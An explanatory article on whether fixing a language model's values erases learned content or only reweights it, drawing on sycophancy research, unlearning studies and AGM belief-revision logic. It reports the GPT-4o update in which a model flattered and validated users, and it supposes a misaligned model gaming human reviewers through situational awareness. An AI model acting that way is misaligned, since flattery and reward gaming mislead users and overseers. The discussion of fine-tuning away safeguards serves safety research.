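# Reweighting or erasing learned content when correcting a language model's values

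## Two ways to correct a model's values

A large language model learns to produce text by training on a large amount of writing, and it can pick up tendencies its developers did not want. For instance, it may flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Developers can try to delete the learned material behind such a fault, which is called erasing, or keep the material and change how much it influences the model's behavior, which is called reweighting.

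Researchers often say that a model has values, meaning stable tendencies to favour some outcomes or actions over others. These tendencies show in what the model does and chooses. The term does not imply that anything in the model resembles human conviction.

### How a model gets its tendencies

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts these weights, which store what the model has learned. When someone uses the trained model, the weights stay fixed, and the layers process the text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, that differ with every input.

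The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in a document, and the result is a base model. To continue a story in which a man writes a lukewarm reference for a colleague because he wants the same job, the network has to keep track of what both people want as well as the grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, each with its own traits.

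Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Developers first train the base model on a broad set of good answers. Then they have it write answers, score these with several reward signals (is the answer correct, is it safe, do users like it) and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The mix of signals shapes the model's behaviour. In Marks and colleagues' account, post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, using material from pretraining. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is even roughly right, the network has already learned what it needs to act as a flatterer before post-training starts.

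### Knowing, having the concept, being disposed

Flattery is a useful running example because it has happened at scale. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A developer who wants to correct a model like that has to decide what the correction should change.

A correction could target knowledge, meaning facts and procedures, such as that 18 − 12 is 6 or how to phrase a compliment. It could target the concept of the bad trait, an internal representation that separates flattery from deserved agreement. Or it could target the disposition, the tendency to flatter when the occasion arises. People often have the knowledge and the concept without the disposition. An honest critic, for example, knows what flattery is and could produce some on request.

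A language model can also have the facts and hardly any disposition to agree with a user who gets them wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) wrote simple prompts in which a user states a belief, for example that 18 − 12 = 5, and then asks for the answer. They kept only the items that Qwen3-30B-Instruct got right in reply to a neutral question, so that ignorance could not explain an error. On these items, the model echoed the user's false claim close to 0% of the time.

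The model also had a direction in its internal space that works like the concept of sycophantic agreement. To find it, the researchers took the model's average activations on examples of agreement with a false claim and subtracted the average on examples without such agreement. In the middle layers, this direction separated sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly (above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers added it to the activations, the model began to agree with false claims, while its rates of genuine agreement and of praise barely changed.

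The starting rate was near zero in large part because of the set-up, since few people would expect a competent model to give in to a user on two-digit subtraction. On a harder set of questions, built around popular misconceptions and not filtered for what the model knew, 49.8% of outputs agreed with the user's misinformation before any steering. Some of that agreement may reflect ignorance, but the result still suggests that the tendency to agree depends heavily on context, which would make it harder to isolate and remove as a single part. The direction for praise was nearly orthogonal to the directions for both kinds of agreement, so suppressing compliments may not stop a model from giving in on facts.

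Marks and colleagues point to earlier work by Templeton and others, who found internal features that respond strongly to sycophancy in human-written text. Injecting those features into the activations made the assistant sycophantic. The model therefore seems to use the same representation to recognize flattery and to produce it, so a correction that destroyed this representation might remove both abilities.

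Researchers who test models from the outside have begun to make a similar distinction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested propensities such as risk aversion and the tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know. Systems with similar capabilities differed in their propensities, and those differences predicted differences in task performance.

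### Telling erasing from reweighting

The two kinds of correction differ in what it takes to bring the model's flattery back. Either can make the flattery stop, so testing whether the model still flatters doesn't show which kind was used.

Erasing means changing a model so that the content is gone, and getting it back costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. Reweighting means leaving the content in the model while changing how strongly, or in which contexts, it governs behaviour. Write $c_{\text{corrected}}$ for the cost, in training examples or computing time, of restoring the content to its old level in the corrected model, and $c_{\text{fresh}}$ for the cost of teaching it to the same level to a comparable model that never had it. The ratio

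$$r = \frac{c_{\text{corrected}}}{c_{\text{fresh}}}$$

is near 1 after erasing and well below 1 after reweighting. To take invented numbers: if a fresh model needs 10,000 examples before it flatters habitually, and the corrected model relapses after 50, then *r* is 0.005 and the content never left. A ratio of 0.5 would be partial erasure, so the distinction comes in degrees.

Research on data deletion supplies a stricter standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about terminology, want to reserve the name "machine unlearning" for it. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set (the examples whose influence has to go) and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. An unlearning method succeeds if the models it yields are statistically close to models trained on $R$ alone:

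$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\mathsf{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau .$$

Here $\Theta_D$ and $\Theta_R$ are models trained on $D$ and on $R$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models that a procedure produces, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Training a model to refuse certain questions does not meet this standard, even if the model refuses reliably.

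The standard is hard to apply to values. Nobody can list the documents that teach a model to flatter, for example, because flattery appears throughout human writing. Yoon and colleagues observe that a request to "forget harmful behavior" requires a policy decision about where the boundary lies before it requires a dataset. The cost ratio doesn't require a list of documents, but it does require a comparison model that never had the content, and no ordinary pretrained model meets that requirement for flattery.

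Experiments on image classifiers show how much the comparison matters. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods. After applying each one, the experimenters tried to restore the removed class by adjusting the network's internal features, and with most methods they largely succeeded. They also succeeded with models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because pretraining had already put the useful features there. A weak output is also poor evidence of removal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes between a feature's small output and its weakened contribution inside the network, and either can occur without the other.

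Much of the literature calls the two outcomes removal and suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, treats suppression as the pragmatic choice because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that confusing the two misleads people about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. Suppression is one form of reweighting, and strengthening a rival tendency, such as candour, is another.

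Developers have three main tools for the job:

- Unlearning trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples, preferences or rewards; a developer might reward candid answers over flattering ones.
- Steering leaves the weights alone and shifts the activations along a chosen direction while the model is running, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did.

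Steering can only suppress learned content, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Changing the weights may remove the content or only mask it, and the name of the method is not enough to tell which happened.

### The case against erasing values

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, conclude that removing targeted knowledge cannot, on its own, reliably change a model's value alignment. They argue that knowledge is typically localised in the network, whereas capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge interacting and are spread through the parameters. They describe value alignment as "an emergent property of the model's broader knowledge and capabilities".

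It is unclear which facts one would delete to correct the flatterer. Its knowledge of arithmetic is not at fault, and it needs to know compliments to write a decent wedding speech. Deletion can also leave blind spots. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities and so fails to notice and avoid similar ones in a new context.

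Yet Barez and colleagues also list value correction among the possible uses of unlearning, along with the removal of situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is an AI system in training or under test. A model with bad goals could use this knowledge, for instance to exploit the known biases of human reviewers and earn higher scores. These proposals are largely compatible with their negative claim, because they define unlearning broadly enough to cover behaviours as well as knowledge, and the claim concerns only the removal of knowledge by itself. Removing situational awareness could be well worth doing because it would take away a means of pursuing bad goals, but it would not correct the goals themselves. They support the negative claim by argument and report no experiment that tried to change a value by deleting knowledge and failed.

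Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on capability control, that controlling what a model can do and aligning it with human values are separate goals. Alignment depends on context, since an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical elsewhere, whereas capability control sets hard limits that hold in every context and against users who actively try to get round them. Their example is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which they consider illegitimate in any setting. Developers currently pursue both goals in the same post-training, and Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the resulting loss of performance. Their main evidence is that models trained this way refuse many harmless requests, which is consistent with the conjecture but does not establish it.

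Flattery falls on the alignment side of this division. Warm praise is right for a nervous beginner but wrong for a surgeon asking whether a plan is safe, so the correction has to adjust how much the model praises and when, which reweighting is designed to do. Some dispositions are harder to place. A developer might want a model to be unwilling to deceive its overseers in any context. That sounds like a hard limit, but willingness to deceive is a tendency, with no corresponding body of knowledge. The division is not enough by itself to determine which approach to take for values like this.

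### The case for erasing

The argument for erasing is that content a developer has only given less weight can come back. The GPT-4o update that unintentionally made the model sycophantic may be an example. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This early diagnosis leaves open whether an old tendency resurfaced or the ratings taught the model a new one. Only a comparison with a model that had never been prone to flattery could show which happened.

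Other ordinary training can have the same effect. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. If a correction had erased the tendency toward sycophancy, later training for warmth would have to create it from scratch.

This argument favours erasing only if erasing is possible. Barez and colleagues hold that unlearning methods based on fine-tuning or basic parameter adjustments typically mask capabilities, and that even a little further training on harmless, unrelated data can bring removed knowledge back. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that imperfect removal is still worthwhile, because making recovery harder stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. That reply suits hazardous knowledge, which attackers may try to recover,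 but a removed value can also return during routine updates without any attacker. For values, the useful question is whether recovery takes more training than those updates happen to supply.

### Public weights and hosted models

Who holds the weights affects how much it matters that content can return. Users can reach a hosted, or closed-weight, model only through the company's service, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run or alter them.

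OpenAI could reverse the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It finished rolling out the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the same company's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month at the time of writing. No one can recall those copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot make sure that users adopt a fix.

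Reweighting can be enough for a company that hosts its own model, because the company can watch for the bad behavior to return, adjust the balance and try again. Once the weights are public, a user can leave out the system prompt and any steering, and can fine-tune away whatever post-training put in. The developer therefore has a stronger reason to erase bad content before release, but erasing it is no easier. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that resistance to tampering can therefore only make tampering onerous.

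They also find that filtering entire science or engineering domains out of the training data appears to build more durable safeguards, while filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Someone who restores a model's knowledge of pathogens may endanger strangers, whereas someone who fine-tunes a public model to flatter mostly affects themselves. For a trait like flattery, the more serious worry is that a business will adapt the model for some innocent purpose and bring the trait back without noticing.

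The two settings overlap. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite broke safeguards this way. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could also alter them as freely as anyone who downloads a public model can alter its weights.

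## Removing a belief in the logic of belief change

Whether a deleted tendency can return depends partly on what the deletion leaves behind. Since the 1980s, logicians have studied a simpler version of this problem, asking which of her other beliefs a reasoner should keep when she gives one up. The standard treatment is AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied a similar question in law, about which provisions of a legal code should remain when one is repealed.

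The theory's theorems do not carry over to language models because they are about sentences, and a language model is not made of sentences. The theory is useful here because it distinguishes several things people mean by removing a belief.

### Belief sets and three kinds of change

AGM theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set $K$, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. If $K$ contains "Cleopatra had a son", it also contains "Cleopatra had a son or a daughter" and infinitely many other consequences that nobody would think about. If $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ is the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences $A$, then $K$ is a belief set exactly when $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$.

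No real person believes every logical consequence of what she believes. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted a belief set as the sentences someone is committed to believing, whether or not she has noticed the commitment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*).

A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, $K + p$, adds a sentence $p$ and removes nothing, so $K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$.
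- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and adds nothing.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

Expansion has only one possible result, but contraction and revision usually have several. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example about a reasoner who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. She then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. She has to give up at least one of her three beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. AGM theory uses preferences to make the choice, such as an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant she would be to give them up.

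### The six postulates for contraction

Instead of prescribing a single way to contract, AGM theory sets conditions that any reasonable contraction should meet. There are six basic ones.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \div p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p)$ | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p)$ | Unless $p$ is a logical truth, it no longer follows from what remains. |
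| Inclusion | $K \div p \subseteq K$ | Contraction adds no new beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, then $K \div p = K$ | Removing something the reasoner did not believe changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K \div p = K \div q$ | The wording of $p$ makes no difference to the result. |
| Recovery | $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$ | Removing $p$ and adding it back restores every original belief. |

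Some of these postulates have critics. Success rules out a reasoner who refuses to give up certain beliefs that are not logical truths. Inclusion is a little artificial because people usually stop believing something after learning something new, which arguably belongs in the resulting set of beliefs.

Recovery is the most disputed postulate and the one that matters most for erasing. A reasoner who discards all her beliefs except the logical truths whenever she loses a single belief still satisfies the first five postulates, and only recovery rules her out. Gärdenfors wanted contraction to lose as little as possible. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) calls this idea the principle of minimal change and places it at the core of the postulates for both contraction and revision.

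### How to build a contraction

The 1985 paper also gave a recipe, called partial meet contraction. To remove $p$ from $K$:

1. Find every subset of $K$ that does not imply $p$ and that would imply $p$ if it kept any more of $K$. Logicians call these subsets remainders and write the collection of them as $K \bot p$.
2. Choose the best remainders with a selection function $\gamma$, which encodes what the reasoner most wants to keep.
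3. Keep only what the chosen remainders have in common: $K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \bot p)$.

If $p$ is a logical truth, there are no remainders and $K$ stays as it was.

For example, let $s$ be "Cleopatra had a son" and $d$ "Cleopatra had a daughter", and let these be the only basic sentences in the language. The reasoner believes both, so $K = \mathrm{Cn}(\{s, d\})$, and she wants to give up $s$. There are two remainders. One is $\mathrm{Cn}(\{d\})$, in which she still believes that Cleopatra had a daughter. The other is $\mathrm{Cn}(\{s \leftrightarrow d\})$, in which she believes only that Cleopatra had either both or neither. If she can't choose between them, she keeps their overlap, $\mathrm{Cn}(\{s \rightarrow d\})$, in which she believes only that if Cleopatra had a son, Cleopatra also had a daughter.

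Contraction also gives a way to define revision, through the Levi identity:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p .$$

To come to believe $p$, a reasoner first stops believing that $p$ is false and then adds $p$. This identity also shows why the selection function should avoid the extremes of always selecting a single remainder or always selecting all of them. A belief set can be represented as the set of possible worlds, or complete descriptions of how things might be, that the reasoner has not ruled out. When she gives up $\neg p$, she lets in some worlds where $p$ is true, and when she adds $p$, she discards all the others. If she always selects a single remainder, she lets in only one new world and ends up with an opinion on every question the language can express. Selecting all the remainders lets in every world where $p$ is true, so she ends up believing only $p$ and its consequences.

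Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies all six postulates, so any contraction built by the recipe also satisfies the recovery postulate.

### What recovery leaves behind

Suppose a reasoner believes $p$ and $q$, and loses $q$ when she gives up $p$. By recovery, adding $p$ to what remains brings $q$ back:

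$$q \in \mathrm{Cn}\big((K \div p) \cup \{p\}\big).$$

If $q$ follows from some sentences together with $p$, then "if $p$ then $q$" follows from those sentences alone. The contracted set contains all its own consequences, and therefore

$$(p \rightarrow q) \in K \div p .$$

This holds for every belief $q$ she lost. She keeps the conditional $p \rightarrow q$, so once she believes $p$ again, she regains $q$ by ordinary inference.

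Such conditionals always survive, although she may never have thought about any of them. They were in $K$ from the start, because $q$ implies $p \rightarrow q$, and they can't help anyone derive $p$. If some sentences together with $p \rightarrow q$ implied $p$, those sentences alone would imply $(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow p$. In classical logic this is equivalent to $p$, so the sentences would have implied $p$ without the conditional. Since dropping the conditional doesn't help remove $p$, a reasoner who wants to lose as little as possible has no reason to drop it.

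Recovery is a desirable property for that reasoner. Someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there seems to return to exactly her earlier state. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) quotes a 1982 passage in which Gärdenfors defended recovery on the same grounds, arguing that it is reasonable to expect all the old beliefs back when the removed one returns.

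The same property is a defect for anyone who wants content gone. Suppose that giving up $p$ makes the reasoner lose 1,000 other beliefs, none of which follows from the rest. Adding back the single sentence $p$ restores them all, whereas someone who never held them would have to learn them one at a time. If every sentence takes the same effort to teach, the cost ratio $r$ (the effort of restoring content divided by the effort of teaching it afresh) is about 0.001. By that measure, an AGM contraction is far from erasure, even though it satisfies Success and the reasoner has sincerely stopped believing all 1,000.

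### Cleopatra's children

Recovery can also give the wrong answer for an ordinary reasoner. In an example retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son ($s$) and a daughter ($d$), and believes both. A knowledgeable friend tells her the book is a historical novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any child, which means contracting by $s \vee d$. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She should now believe only that, but recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, even though her only evidence for this is the novel.

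The result follows from two conditionals that the novel's reader still believes after the contraction: "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" and "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a daughter." The novel was her only reason for believing either.

A second counterexample shows that learning something other than the removed belief can also bring back what was lost with it. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. New information makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later she learns that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal. Because her belief set still contains "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", she must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

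One can try to avoid these results by denying that contraction describes a real change of mind. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) concedes that recovery may be open to scrutiny if contraction means an actual change in response to some input, but offers another interpretation under which recovery is entirely natural. This defence doesn't help a developer much, because correcting a model actually changes it.

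Recovery is hard to drop because postulates proposed in its place can imply it. A natural substitute is core-retainment, which allows the reasoner to discard a belief only if that belief contributes in some way to her believing $p$. For belief sets, core-retainment implies recovery, though it sounds weaker, because the leftover conditionals never contribute to $p$ and so she has to keep them. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) uses the phrase "pertinacity of recovery" for the way recovery returns when theorists replace it with other postulates. Some contractions, such as severe withdrawal, avoid recovery, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible one for belief sets as an open problem.

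### Belief bases and the coin

A more promising approach is to represent the reasoner's beliefs with a belief base $A$, which contains only the sentences she holds independently. Her other beliefs follow from these, so her belief set is $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$, and a derived belief disappears when the base no longer implies it. A belief set alone gives "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" the same standing as "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*", though people believe the first only because it follows from the second.

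Levi's coin example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, shows the difference. A reasoner believes that someone tossed a coin ($c$) and that it landed heads ($h$). She wants to consider whether it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, so she first removes $c$ and then adds it back as a supposition.

If a person contracts her belief set by removing $c$ (someone tossed the coin), she still believes "if someone tossed the coin, it landed heads". When she restores $c$, she also regains $h$ (the coin landed heads) and concludes that the coin was bound to land heads, which is clearly wrong.

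Now suppose she contracts a belief base $\{p_1, \ldots, p_n, c, h\}$, where $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are unrelated background beliefs. A coin can't land heads unless someone tosses it, so $h$ implies $c$, and both have to go. The only remainder is $\{p_1, \ldots, p_n\}$. Restoring $c$ gives

$$(K \div c) + c = \mathrm{Cn}(\{p_1, \ldots, p_n, c\}),$$

which does not contain $h$. The conditional was never in the base. She held it only because she believed $h$, and it went when $h$ did.

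But contracting a base does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose her base had contained $c$ and, as an independent belief, "if someone tossed the coin, it landed heads" (perhaps she had seen that the coin had two heads). She would have derived $h$ from these and had the same belief set as before. Contracting by $c$ would leave the conditional in place, so restoring $c$ would restore $h$. What comes back therefore depends on which beliefs she held independently and which she derived, as well as on which beliefs she held.

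Two reasoners can therefore agree on everything and still respond differently to the same correction. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. Surveying their opinions beforehand would not have revealed this difference. If something similar holds for language models, two models that give the same answers could react quite differently to the same unlearning procedure.

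### Forgetting the vocabulary

In all these examples the reasoner can still talk about whatever she has stopped believing. Logicians also study a more drastic operation, usually called forgetting. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, illustrate the difference with a knowledge base about food and drink. Removing the claim that white wine goes well with fish is a contraction, whereas forgetting would remove all information about white wine, which means suppressing part of the vocabulary.

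Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, gives a general definition. Let $\sigma$ be the vocabulary of a language, $\rho$ the part to forget, and $\mathcal{L}_{\sigma \setminus \rho}$ the set of sentences that use only the rest. Forgetting $\rho$ in a set of sentences $\Gamma$ gives

$$\mathcal{F}(\Gamma, \rho) = \mathrm{Cn}(\Gamma) \cap \mathcal{L}_{\sigma \setminus \rho} .$$

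Forgetting keeps only the consequences of $\Gamma$ that do not mention the forgotten terms. Unlike contraction, it needs no selection function, because it has only one possible result.

In *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who has observed an animal. She believes that penguins are birds, that whatever flies is a bird and not a penguin, and that a bird that does not fly is a penguin. After she forgets "penguin", she still believes that if the animal flies, it is a bird. But if someone reintroduces the word and tells her the animal is a penguin, she can't infer that it is a bird or that it doesn't fly without learning about penguins again.

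Forgetting also gives a different result in the Cleopatra example. If the reader of the novel forgets the terms for Cleopatra's son and daughter, she keeps no conditionals about them. If she then regains the terms and is told that Cleopatra had a son or a daughter, she will believe only that. Forgetting is therefore much closer to erasing than contraction is, though Delgrande notes that the two may converge when the thing to remove is a single basic sentence.

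Forgetting removes much more than a single belief. Delgrande imagines a reasoner who believes that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers. The climate changes, and they start to arrive with the blackcurrant instead. If she forgets hummingbirds to accommodate this change, she also loses what she knew about their size and colouring. She only needs to stop believing one claim, so forgetting is the wrong operation for her.

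Forgetting can also remove less than one might expect, because every consequence that doesn't contain the forgotten terms survives. For example, forgetting $q$ when the beliefs are "if $p$ then $q$" and "if $q$ then $r$" leaves "if $p$ then $r$", so the reasoner can still infer $r$ from $p$.

Researchers disagree about whether to call contraction "forgetting". Delgrande does not. Becker and colleagues prefer a broader, common-sense use of the word that covers several kinds of forgetting, but they also find that contraction and Delgrande's forgetting differ in substance. When they rewrote Delgrande's conditions to apply to removing a sentence instead of a term, only trivial operations satisfied them.

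### Which kind of removal machine unlearning aims at

Researchers working on language models have borrowed from this theory without settling which of its operations unlearning corresponds to. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests how models respond when the evidence for a claim in their prompt is withdrawn. It defines AGM contraction and lists unlearning, continual learning and model editing as concerned with related changes in the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. The term "unlearning" covers several aims, which correspond to different parts of the logic.

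Data deletion is most like an operation on a belief base. In this analogy, the training documents are the base, and what the model learns from them is the set of consequences. Deletion removes some documents from the base and keeps whatever the others support. Yoon and colleagues defend a standard that fits this picture, in which the unlearned model is compared with one trained only on the retain set. Deletion need not satisfy Success, because the model may learn the same fact from the remaining documents. Becker and colleagues similarly argue that deleting data is not enough for the European right to be forgotten if an AI system fitted to the data can still infer what it contained.

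Removing a single belief, such as a false claim about a person, calls for contraction. The model should stop asserting the claim but still be able to discuss the person and the topic, at least to say that the claim is false.

Hazardous knowledge is closer to a case for forgetting. A developer who wants a model to be unable to help make a pathogen more lethal would probably be glad if it lost the technical concepts as well as the individual facts. Forgetting would still have both drawbacks. The loss could spread to harmless biology, as it did to the colour of the hummingbirds, and the model could still draw a dangerous conclusion if it doesn't need the deleted concepts to reach it.

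Contraction fits the correction of values better. Someone correcting a model that flatters wants to remove the disposition to flatter and keep the concept of flattery, much as contraction removes a belief and keeps the language. But contracting a belief set also leaves in place everything needed to restore what was removed. A developer would therefore want something like contraction of a belief base, which keeps the concept and removes the links that would revive the tendency. Whether any training method can do this to a network is an empirical question.

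### Recovery and relearning

Relearning, which is further training that brings removed content back, closely resembles recovery. In both, adding a little restores much more than was added, because the removal left connections intact. This is only an analogy, so measurements of relearning have to be judged independently of it.

The most basic difference is that networks store no sentences. The conditional $p \rightarrow q$ is a definite item in a belief set, and one can prove that it is there. No known part of a network's weights corresponds to "if this topic comes up, then that fact". The closest counterpart may be a surviving internal representation, such as the direction for sycophantic agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. Further training could reconnect such a representation to the model's answers.

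It is also unclear what it means for a model to give up a belief. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, criticise the field for writing down postulates without saying what it is for an agent to believe something. This is a practical problem for language models. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* cites studies in which researchers read the truth of statements off a model's internal states, and others in which internal signals of correctness differed from the model's answers. A procedure could therefore satisfy Success if belief is defined by the model's answers but not if it is defined by what its internal states encode.

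Recovery also restores every lost belief exactly as it was, whereas a retrained network might regain only some of the facts, regain them less reliably, or produce something that only resembles the original. The postulate is either satisfied or violated, so it can't describe partial restoration. The cost ratio handles this better because it can be calculated for any level of restored performance.

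Removed content also returns under different conditions in AGM theory and in neural networks. In AGM theory, the lost beliefs return when the reasoner adds $p$, or something that implies $p$, as the news about shoplifting did. Adding an unrelated sentence does not restore them through the leftover conditionals. Barez and colleagues report that a little training on harmless, unrelated data can bring removed knowledge back in a network, which the postulates give no reason to expect.

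The comparison also fails on consistency. When a reasoner revises her beliefs, she must give up old ones that contradict the new one. Training does not require this consistency. A model can learn to be candid in one kind of conversation and go on flattering in another, so teaching it the opposite of a bad tendency does not guarantee that anything has been removed.

AGM theory is a standard for ideal reasoners, and it is hard to meet even with conventional software. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, which makes it infeasible in practice for large collections of beliefs. They also note that the theory offers little guidance on where a system should get its preferences about which beliefs to keep.

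Those preferences matter because a plain belief set does not include them. Friedman and Halpern describe an agent who believes both $p$ and $q$ and then learns that at least one of them is false. She should keep whichever she believed more firmly. Her belief set is the same whichever that is, because it records only which sentences she believes, not how firmly.

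## Changing how firmly a belief is held

An entrenchment ordering ranks beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner would give them up, information that a belief set leaves out. Changing the ordering without changing the beliefs is a counterpart in the logic to reweighting.

### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that a reasoner who has to give up some beliefs should give up those that explain little and carry little information. In a choice between a law of nature and a single observation, for example, she should generally keep the law. The notation $p \le q$ means that $p$ is at most as entrenched as $q$, and $p < q$ means that $p$ is less entrenched than $q$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five standard postulates for this ordering.

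| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If $p \le q$ and $q \le r$, then $p \le r$ | The ordering is consistent along a chain. |
| Dominance | If $p \vdash q$, then $p \le q$ | A sentence is at most as entrenched as anything it implies. |
| Conjunctiveness | $p \le (p \wedge q)$ or $q \le (p \wedge q)$ | A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its parts. |
| Minimality | If $K$ is consistent, then $p \notin K$ if and only if $p \le q$ for all $q$ | The sentences she does not believe are exactly those at the bottom. |
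| Maximality | If $q \le p$ for all $q$, then $p \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$ | Only logical truths are at the top. |

Dominance holds because a person cannot give up a consequence of $p$ and keep $p$. Conjunctiveness holds because giving up "$p$ and $q$" means giving up at least one of the two. Together with Transitivity, these conditions make any two sentences comparable. The conjunction $p \wedge q$ is at most as entrenched as either part and at least as entrenched as one of them, so either $p \le q$ or $q \le p$. Comparability is a demanding requirement, because a person may have no idea whether she would sooner give up her belief about the date of Waterloo or about her neighbour's surname. Lindström and Rabinowicz dropped comparability, and a contraction can then have more than one acceptable result.

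The ordering determines which beliefs survive when she gives up $p$. If $p$ is not a logical truth,

$$q \in K \div p \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \in K \ \text{and}\ p < (p \vee q).$$

The reason for the disjunction is that, to give up $p$, she has to take seriously the most plausible ways $p$ could be false. If she holds "$p$ or $q$" more firmly than $p$, she finds it less plausible that both are false than that $p$ is false. So $q$ is true in the most plausible cases where $p$ is false, and she has no reason to drop it.

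Suppose a woman believes that the library has the book she wants ($a$) and that the rain has stopped ($b$). Each of the four possible worlds gets a rank, a number that measures how firmly she disbelieves it.

| World | Library has the book | Rain has stopped | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | yes | yes | 0 |
| $a\neg b$ | yes | no | 1 |
| $\neg ab$ | no | yes | 2 |
| $\neg a\neg b$ | no | no | 3 |

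She believes whatever is true in every world of rank 0, which here includes both $a$ and $b$. A belief's entrenchment is the rank of the lowest-ranked world in which it is false. So $b$ has entrenchment 1, $a$ has 2, and "$a$ or $b$" has 3.

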